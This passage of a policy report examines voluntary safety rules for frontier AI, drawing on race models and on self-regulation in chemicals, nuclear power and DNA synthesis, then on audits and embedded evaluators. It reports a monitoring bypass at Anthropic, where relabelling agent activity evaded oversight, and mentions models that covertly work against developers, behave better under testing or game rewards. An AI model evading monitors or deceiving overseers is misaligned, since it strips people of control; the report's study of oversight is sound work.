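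| Chance of disaster from carelessness | Better for the two companies together | What companies tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Careless | Careless |
| 33% to 78% | Careful | Careless |
| Above 78% | Careful | Careful |

Rules are useful in the middle range. Punishing all carelessness would help there, but in the model it could also stop risk-taking that benefits the companies when the danger is low. Han and colleagues instead let developers promise each other to be careful, and punish only those who break the promise, by slowing them down. A developer that openly refuses to promise faces no penalty, but its rival then has no agreement to keep and can race too.

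This arrangement reduced carelessness in the middle range without suppressing it in the low-danger range. It worked best when punishment hurt the offender much more than the punisher. When punishing a cheater slowed both companies equally, some developers signed and then cheated. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results, and weaker penalties again improved safety less.

The paper is therefore evidence for voluntary promises that are binding once made. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce them. Companies are free to make promises under the 2026 accord, but it states no penalty for breaking them.

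In the model's low-danger range, a 30% chance of disaster can look acceptable because the disaster wipes out only the careless company's winnings. If it could kill thousands of people outside the company, society would want caution at a much lower risk. The arrangement would then leave a serious gap, because a dangerous developer can escape punishment by refusing to sign.

### Fear of a shared disaster

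If a disaster would also ruin the company, it has a reason to be careful even if nobody would detect its rushing. In the two-company example, suppose each company that rushes adds an expected loss of 0.5 to both. A company then earns 3.5 by rushing against a careful rival, which is still more than the 3 it would earn by being careful too. If its rival rushes, it earns 0 by rushing and −0.5 by being careful. Both companies therefore rush. Being careful becomes the better choice only when a company's own rushing adds more than 1 to its own expected loss.

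In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied whether this fear could slow a race without government involvement. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, but by 5% if both kept pace with safety research. Keeping pace together would be worth more once racing brought a disaster risk of over about 5% a year. Each firm might still want to break away, so joint restraint also has to survive that temptation. Fudenberg and Koh found that:

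- when the risk is low, the firms race;
- when it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace, depending on what each expects of the other;
- when it is high, racing by both is no longer stable, and restraint can last.

Restraint is easier when safety research moves faster and companies are more patient. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company that hides its best model until release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A voluntary rule could help in the intermediate case by giving each company reason to expect the other to hold back, particularly if it also required them to disclose what their internal models can do.

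Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about voluntary action. He models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger it adds and gains commercially from arriving earlier. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they share a limit on the computing used to make models more capable, set only to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

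If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. In the model, the 2026 accord doesn't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Its audits could still reduce risk by encouraging more safety work, but probably not enough. Even if every laboratory devoted 25% of its computing to safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%.

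Gan calls these figures illustrative, and several of the main ones come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also chose the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so the finding that competition explains most of the racing depends partly on that choice. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, competition accounts for 44% of the extra risk from racing, compared with 65% in the main case. Both figures are averages of two calculation methods.

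Companies also have to agree that the danger exists. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Rugaber and colleagues report that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down fears of runaway AI. All their companies signed the same accord later that month, but a leader who thinks disaster is unlikely has less reason to keep a burdensome promise.

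### Reputation, staff and founders

In most of these models, companies want only profit. Askell and colleagues call this assumption a kind of worst case and do not find it plausible. They also warn that it can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to care only about profit will not trust them to be careful and may itself start to rush.

Reputation can be counted in the compliance condition as part of what a company loses if caught. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, shows that a monopolist making a single sale may offer a product of low environmental quality because buyers can't check it. If it expects to deal with them repeatedly, it may do better by building a reputation for quality. For an AI developer, this motive could weaken near the end of a race, because a company that expects one more advance to put it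 permanently ahead may care less about what customers will think of it in five years.

Employees know things that outsiders don't, so they can make a breach easier to detect. Some may also leave over a breach, which can hurt the company. But employees who own shares also gain if their company stays ahead, and managers can ignore staff who object.

Founders can accept costs that an ordinary profit-seeking company would not, especially if they control enough votes to overrule other shareholders. Askell and colleagues expect motives other than profit to favour responsible development in nearly every case. In the exception they note, a company might release a system it considers worse than no system at all because it thinks a rival's would be worse still.

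This exception could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a founder believes the world will suffer if a reckless rival wins, and counts that harm as a loss to the company. Being careful while the rival rushes might then be worth −3 instead of 0. Rushing too would earn 1, or −1 after a guaranteed penalty of 2, so the founder would still rush. The penalty would have to exceed 4 to change that decision, whereas a penalty just over 1 would stop a founder who cared only about the company's profits.

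## How well have voluntary rules worked in other hazardous industries?

Voluntary rules have a mixed record. American nuclear plants became much safer after their owners agreed to inspect one another, while a federal regulator had the power to close any plant. Chemical companies that signed a code of conduct and assessed their own compliance probably had fewer accidents as a result, but they polluted no less than companies that did not sign. The evidence on voluntary rules for genetic engineering and made-to-order DNA is more limited.

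| Case | The rule | Who checked | What followed a breach | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, from 1989 | Over 100 management practices, with no limits on emissions | The companies themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | Possible expulsion, unused in the first decade | Probably fewer accidents, but no less pollution |
| Nuclear power, from 1979 | Operating standards that often exceed the law | An industry institute, with engineers from other plants | Pressure from other chief executives, then suspension | Large improvements, but no non-members to compare |
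| Genetic engineering, from 1976 | Stricter containment for riskier experiments | Local committees and a federal funding agency | Loss of grants, but no penalty for companies | No known disaster, though the danger was smaller than feared |
| DNA synthesis, from 2009 | Checks on orders and customers | Mostly the providers themselves | Usually nothing | 36 of 38 providers shipped disguised fragments of a dangerous virus |

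### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak hurt the reputation of the whole American chemical industry, because most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. No company could repair the industry's reputation alone, so the main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to take part.

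Members accepted ten principles and six codes of practice. The codes covered how companies should organise their work but did not set results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or using less paper in its offices.

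Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of the study.

### The selection problem

Comparing members with non-members isn't enough to show whether such a programme works, because companies choose whether to join, which researchers call the selection problem. Suppose members' plants each release 120 tonnes of a chemical a year and other plants release 100. The programme may have made its members careless, or dirtier companies may have joined because they had more to gain from its reputation. Selection can also make a useless programme look effective if the companies that join were about to clean up anyway.

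King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using a federal database in which plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. The companies that joined the program were dirtier than their peers at the start and then improved more slowly than non-members.

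Members' slower improvement was statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for measured factors such as size and earlier emissions, but not when they controlled for every lasting difference between companies, including unmeasured ones. The stricter test, however, relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it didn't speed it up.

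The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Members improved at the same rate after 1989 as before, but non-members improved faster, possibly because the programme shifted public attention to them. If so, the programme may have reduced pollution in a way nobody intended.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly. They looked for factors that affect whether a company joins but don't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly reduce pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then pollutes less than similar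 plants elsewhere, the programme is probably the reason. The method fails if lessons from New Jersey also make it much cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant.

The published study used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of that decline. The earlier version, which covered fewer plants and focused on pollution per employee, found no average difference in most of its tests. The two versions differ on whether Responsible Care made pollution worse, but neither found that it reduced pollution on average.

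### Why accidents fell and pollution did not

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar non-member plants gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

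A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly hurt the neighbours. Companies therefore already wanted fewer explosions, and the codes could help by spreading good practice.

Responsible Care also benefited its members in ways that didn't depend on cleaner plants. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical companies after the industry began to regulate itself. Li and Khanna (2018) found in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* that members also had fewer planned government inspections than non-members. If officials treat membership as a sign of good conduct and inspect less often, a weak voluntary programme can leave the public with less protection than before.

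### What outside certification changed

By 2002 Responsible Care needed reform. Laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Critics also doubted the companies' self-assessments. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

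The association introduced outside certification in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

Third-party certification made no clear difference to pollution or accidents. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they would probably have detected a large one.

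This may be because auditors confirm that a company has a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not that its emissions are low. A plant with excellent procedures and high emissions can pass. But Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than others did.

The chemical industry's own figures don show whether Responsible Care, its voluntary programme, has reduced emissions. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members' emissions of sulphur oxides had fallen by 45% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo outside audits. It gives no comparison with non-members, whose emissions may have fallen too. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox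 had already attributed the whole industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led American nuclear companies to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his counterparts that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that other fuels can replace nuclear power, so one accident could lead a government to close every nuclear plant. Each company therefore had a strong interest in how well the others ran their plants.

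INPO and the industry write the operating standards together, and many of these standards go beyond what the law requires. Teams visit every plant to see how well it meets them. The teams include staff from other companies' plants, who know what to look for and take useful ideas home. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the organisation had about 360 people and an annual budget of $81.6 million. Companies also lent it more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006.

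Each plant receives a written report and a numerical rating. If a company doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company, which would make insurance harder to get. As of 2007, it had never needed to. An insurer jointly owned by the companies can also read the inspection reports and decide whether a plant is still insurable.

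INPO also has a federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses plants and can shut them whether or not INPO objects. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They call the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they take from Joseph Rees, a scholar who studied INPO.

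This arrangement relies on INPO and its members keeping inspection reports confidential, although plants are encouraged to let the commission see the reports on site. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but the public has to trust that the regulator and insurer will act on what they read.

Performance improved a great deal. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91% and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their former level.

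Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this INPO caused, because every company that operates a nuclear plant has belonged from the start, leaving no non-members to compare. Average output was also already rising in the 1970s, before INPO existed, and federal oversight tightened after Three Mile Island. Taylor and Wolak still consider INPO a major factor in the improvement.

The nuclear industry also had unusual advantages. Regulators limited plant owners' revenue, so a company had little to gain by taking extra risks. The industry had few companies, and they competed less than chemical companies did. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, INPO's former chief executive set out to explain why the model works and why it can't be replicated (Ellis 2015).

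After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a safety body for offshore drilling similar to the nuclear industry's. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted any such body to add to strong federal regulation, not replace it.

### Genetic engineering: binding for some, voluntary for others

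In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. They called for a pause on certain experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, the next year to discuss how to resume safely. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for this research.

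The guidelines matched precautions to the expected danger. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and required some work to use weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive if they escaped. They also banned a few kinds of experiment, such as inserting the genes for botulinum toxin. Each institution had to set up a committee to oversee its own researchers.

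Institutions that took NIH money had to comply or risk losing it. This penalty was seldom used, but Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval.

NIH had no such power over companies that didn't take its money. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none. In 1980 NIH set up a voluntary procedure that let companies submit projects for review without giving up trade secrets. Some local governments went further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already made the guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA work in the city, including work by companies.

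No known epidemic has come from this research. That is weak evidence that voluntary compliance worked, because the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than many scientists had feared. A company that ignored the guidelines might also have caused no harm. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978 as the evidence improved. Nobody measured how closely companies followed them compared with universities.

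The episode does show how a government can use funding to make a rule partly binding. This works less well on companies that don't need the money, such as the largest AI developers.

### DNA synthesis: checks on orders and customers

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial providers. Someone could use these services to obtain the genetic material of a dangerous virus without handling the virus. To prevent this, a provider can check whether the requested sequence resembles that of a known pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it.

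Several leading providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023. But a malicious customer needs only one provider that doesn't screen well, so high average compliance offers less protection here than it does against pollution.

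In *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) used simple tricks to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. They placed orders with 38 providers, and 36 shipped the DNA. Selling these fragments was legal, so the test is better evidence of weak screening than of broken promises. It suggests that even a provider that screens in good faith can miss a dangerous order.

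Screening also costs money and can delay legitimate customers. A provider that skips it can offer a lower price or faster delivery.

In 2024 the White House published a framework to press providers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Starting in 2025, scientists with federal grants were to buy only from providers that did so. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. At the start of 2026 the United States had no general law requiring providers to screen. Early that year Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require it.

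### Broad reviews of voluntary programmes

Reviews of many voluntary environmental programmes suggest that most achieve a little. *Reality Check* (Morgenstern and Pizer, 2007) collected case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, and found modest improvements but no convincing evidence of dramatic ones. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Borck and Coglianese, 2009) found mixed results, and stressed how hard it is to separate a programme's effect from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't.

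The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme shows why researchers disagree about whether voluntary rules work. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. One study found that it led to significant reductions. Innes and Sam (2008) note that another study disputed this, arguing that the effect disappears once researchers account for changes over time. If emissions are falling everywhere, participants' emissions can fall sharply even if the programme has no effect.

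According to King's summary of the research at the Tuck School of Business, successful programmes tend to have outside pressure on members from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, impartial compliance checks, often by a third party, and a forum where members can revise the rules as circumstances change. INPO had all three. Responsible Care held plenty of meetings but had no impartial checks in its early years.

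### Lessons from RAND's study of security rules

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines how US industries enforce security standards. Its cases include nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records and payment cards. It concludes that enforcing such standards requires capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies tended to leave gaps in their security.

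The electric grid's early reliability standards are the closest match to a voluntary rule. A blackout in 1965 cut off power to more than 30 million people in the United States and Canada, and the industry set up a council in response to write voluntary reliability standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them. The council itself asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

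Mitch and colleagues also found that companies' statements about their own compliance were unreliable. The Defense Department initially let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but when auditors examined a sample in 2019, some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Health regulators had a similar experience when they began auditing organisations that had previously assessed themselves.

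Outside checks can fail too. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates. Government-run systems also had problems. Officials hadn't updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities in more than a decade, and the number of staff investigating breaches of health records fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose.

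For AI, Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to improve security:

| Approach | Expected security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Standards for developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

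These ratings are informed judgements. Little public data exists on how secure the companies in the case studies were, so Mitch and colleagues couldn't establish which system worked best. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their main recommendation is that strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is smaller.

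The study covers security, such as protecting model weights from theft, but not whether a model is safe to release. Security is probably easier to standardize, because banks, armies and power companies have spent decades learning how to keep intruders out.

### How AI differs

AI has an advantage because fewer than ten companies train frontier models, whereas Responsible Care's association had about 180 members and INPO had 27. A small group can meet often and notice when a member is missing. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a small group could also allow rules that fit each company better.

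But AI developers compete much harder than nuclear operators did. A power company lost little by showing a colleague from another state how it trained its staff, but an AI developer could give away its most valuable secrets by letting a rival's engineers inspect its models. AI companies may also be less afraid of one another's accidents. Taylor and Wolak argue that the financial industry lacks the nuclear industry's incentive to police itself, because people consider finance essential and so wouldn't abandon it after a crisis. If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI, a government may likewise hesitate to shut down the whole industry over one company's mistake.

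The older programmes had more time to improve. Responsible Care took 16 years to move from self-assessment to outside certification, and INPO's results accumulated over 28 years. Frontier developers release new models every few months. A three-year certificate, like those for chemical companies, could still be valid after several generations of models, and the tests auditors used on them, have become obsolete.

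People also agree much less about what counts as safe practice in AI. Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation, and chemical regulators can weigh emissions, but nobody has a comparable measure of how likely a model is to escape its developer's control. Mitch and colleagues found that even on security, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a variety of outside standards. Two auditors could therefore inspect the same company and reasonably disagree about whether it had done enough.

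The recombinant DNA guidelines suggest that rules can be useful before experts agree on the danger. NIH started with strict precautions and relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safe. It could do this because one agency set the rules for everyone it funded. AI developers, by contrast, each revise their own safety frameworks, and some have loosened them partly because of competition, not because tests had shown that the danger was smaller.

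## How can outsiders check whether a company complies?

Outsiders can check whether a company complies by comparing its promises with its records, its working systems and what its employees say. They usually need the company's permission, because most of the evidence is on its premises. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work in their offices, and government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom tested models before release. Employees can also reveal a breach if they are willing to risk their jobs.

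### Testing a model and auditing a company

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. A compliance review examines whether the company did what it promised. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for dangerous abilities before its own staff may use it. An outside laboratory could test the finished model and find it harmless, but the company would still have broken its promise if staff had used the model for three weeks before anyone tested it.

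A company can keep every promise in a weak safety framework and still release a dangerous model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* leaves that problem to a separate "adequacy review" of whether the framework and the way the company applies it reduce the risk enough.

Until recently, most outside checks were capability tests of a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests miss a lot. A model may do damage inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model may behave better when it can tell someone is testing it. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging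 Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### How a compliance review works

A reviewer first needs a standard to judge the company against. The obvious choice is the company's own safety framework, because the company has already accepted it. But frameworks contain broad aims, such as keeping the safety case accurate after release (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). A reviewer can grade the company against that aim as written, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to judgement.

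*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* gives the most detail on the alternative of turning each aim into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For the safety case, these could include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. Controls are easier to follow than a broad aim, but they can be too rigid when a new danger appears. The company, or a firm it hires, usually writes them before the review, so it may be tempted to choose easy ones.

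The company and reviewer then agree on which promises, models and months to examine, and when to hold the review. A company that can call a review whenever it likes may wait until its records look good. A fixed annual date prevents that, although staff may behave better as the date approaches. If a planned release triggers the review, staff behave better just before the release, when it is most useful, but companies will resist anything that could delay a product.

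Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to govern itself, while internal reports and approval emails show whether it has working procedures. Staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which a reviewer follows a process from start to finish, show what people do in practice. Logs, monitoring systems and access to models let the reviewer test the company's claims. For example, the minutes may record that managers approved a release, an email may show that the approval came two days late, and an engineer may explain that the team always asks for approval afterwards.

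Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they test a random sample of controls. Suppose five of a company's 50 controls aren't working and the reviewer tests ten. The reviewer has about a 69% chance of finding at least one failure, but on average will find only one of the five. Finding no failures in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that every control works.

After a review, the reviewer or the company may publish a detailed report, a summary, only a statement that the review happened, or nothing. Keeping the findings confidential, as INPO does with its reports on nuclear plants, can make staff more candid, but the public must then take the result on trust.

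The last step is to fix the problems the reviewer found. Meanwhile, the company can carry on as before, or delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in key areas or in all of them. Requiring full compliance first gives the company the strongest reason to comply, but also a reason to rush the fixes. A follow-up review helps guard against this. For example, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, then updated its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another update if the published changes materially affected its opinions.

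*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* combines these choices into three packages:

| Step | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Gather evidence | High-level documents | Procedures and staff interviews as well | Daily operations and technical systems as well |
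| Set the test | The framework as written | A few simple controls | A full set of controls |
| Tell outsiders | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for governments and customers | A public summary, with private details for governments and customers |
| Respond to failures | No delays | Delays until a few key areas comply | Delays until more key areas comply |
| Repeat | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

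According to the paper, the first two packages are feasible for leading developers. Under the minimalist one, the public would learn almost nothing, because an accounting firm could read some board minutes and find serious failures, and the company could announce only that a review had occurred. The accord's 31 December deadline for engaging an auditor doesn't rule this out.

### Benefits and costs

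People tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and outsiders may notice lapses that a company has missed. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. A credible review can also reassure rivals that might otherwise lower their standards.

Third-party reviews require fees for the reviewers and time from managers, engineers and lawyers, and they increase the risk that secrets leak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties of all kinds at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can limit the risk of leaks by logging what reviewers read, keeping sensitive files in a supervised room, and giving each reviewer access only to what the job requires.

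A review can also be wrong. Clearing a company that has broken its promises may lead the public to trust it more, and wrongly failing a company can damage its reputation.

Legal risk may deter the companies that most want to cooperate. A review can show that managers knew about a danger and did nothing, which could help someone suing the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. A developer can avoid this risk by refusing reviews while they remain voluntary.

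### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, a METR employee did this at Anthropic, spending three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. As Charnock and colleagues explain, the system checked only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting altered the label and let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

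A second assessment was harder. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators permanently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team a month later. Six METR employees received workspace, equipment and access close to that of the company's own risk staff. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access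 and have more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic made a real concession by giving up its veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out the earlier terms, under which Anthropic could block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers had to trust that Anthropic would have treated a damning review the same way. The review was also fairly light, because the METR team worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

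### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, the company named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It sets its own priorities within the access agreed.
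- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

All four projects could be valuable, but none reviews whether OpenAI has followed its safety framework as a whole. For example, an assessor might find that a monitoring system works badly without checking whether managers approved the last release in the way they had promised.

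The terms of Transluce's pilot give OpenAI more control than Anthropic has over METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where some of the worst risks may arise. However, Transluce keeps editorial control, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted version of its report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

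*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an unusual restriction on Apollo's interviews with OpenAI employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent mistakes, since an employee may misunderstand another team's work, but it also lets OpenAI hold back an embarrassing account that Apollo can't prove another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

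NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers the assessors credible, but he thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's promise, even if they plausibly satisfy the 2026 accord. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, by early December, the limits on Apollo's access had raised doubts about whether it could reach a definite finding. Apollo could honestly report that it was unable to reach one, but OpenAI could still say that it had hosted an independent assessment.

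### Government testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with developers. They don't rely on fees from developers and can draw on classified information about weapons and hacking. In late 2024, under earlier names, they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. The reports covered the models' biological, cyber and software-development abilities, but didn't cover whether either company had followed its safety framework.

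Neither institute can stop a release under these agreements. The UK institute also presents itself as a source of evidence, not a regulator, and has said that it doesn't certify models as safe. The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who may redact or delay? | Who publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR has not usually charged developers; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic's pledge covers safety practices, incidents and training | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | METR |
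| OpenAI's four assessors | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a project | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays | The assessors, within agreed limits |
| CAISI | US taxpayers | Officials, under an unpublished framework | Unclear while the framework is unpublished | The government, selectively |
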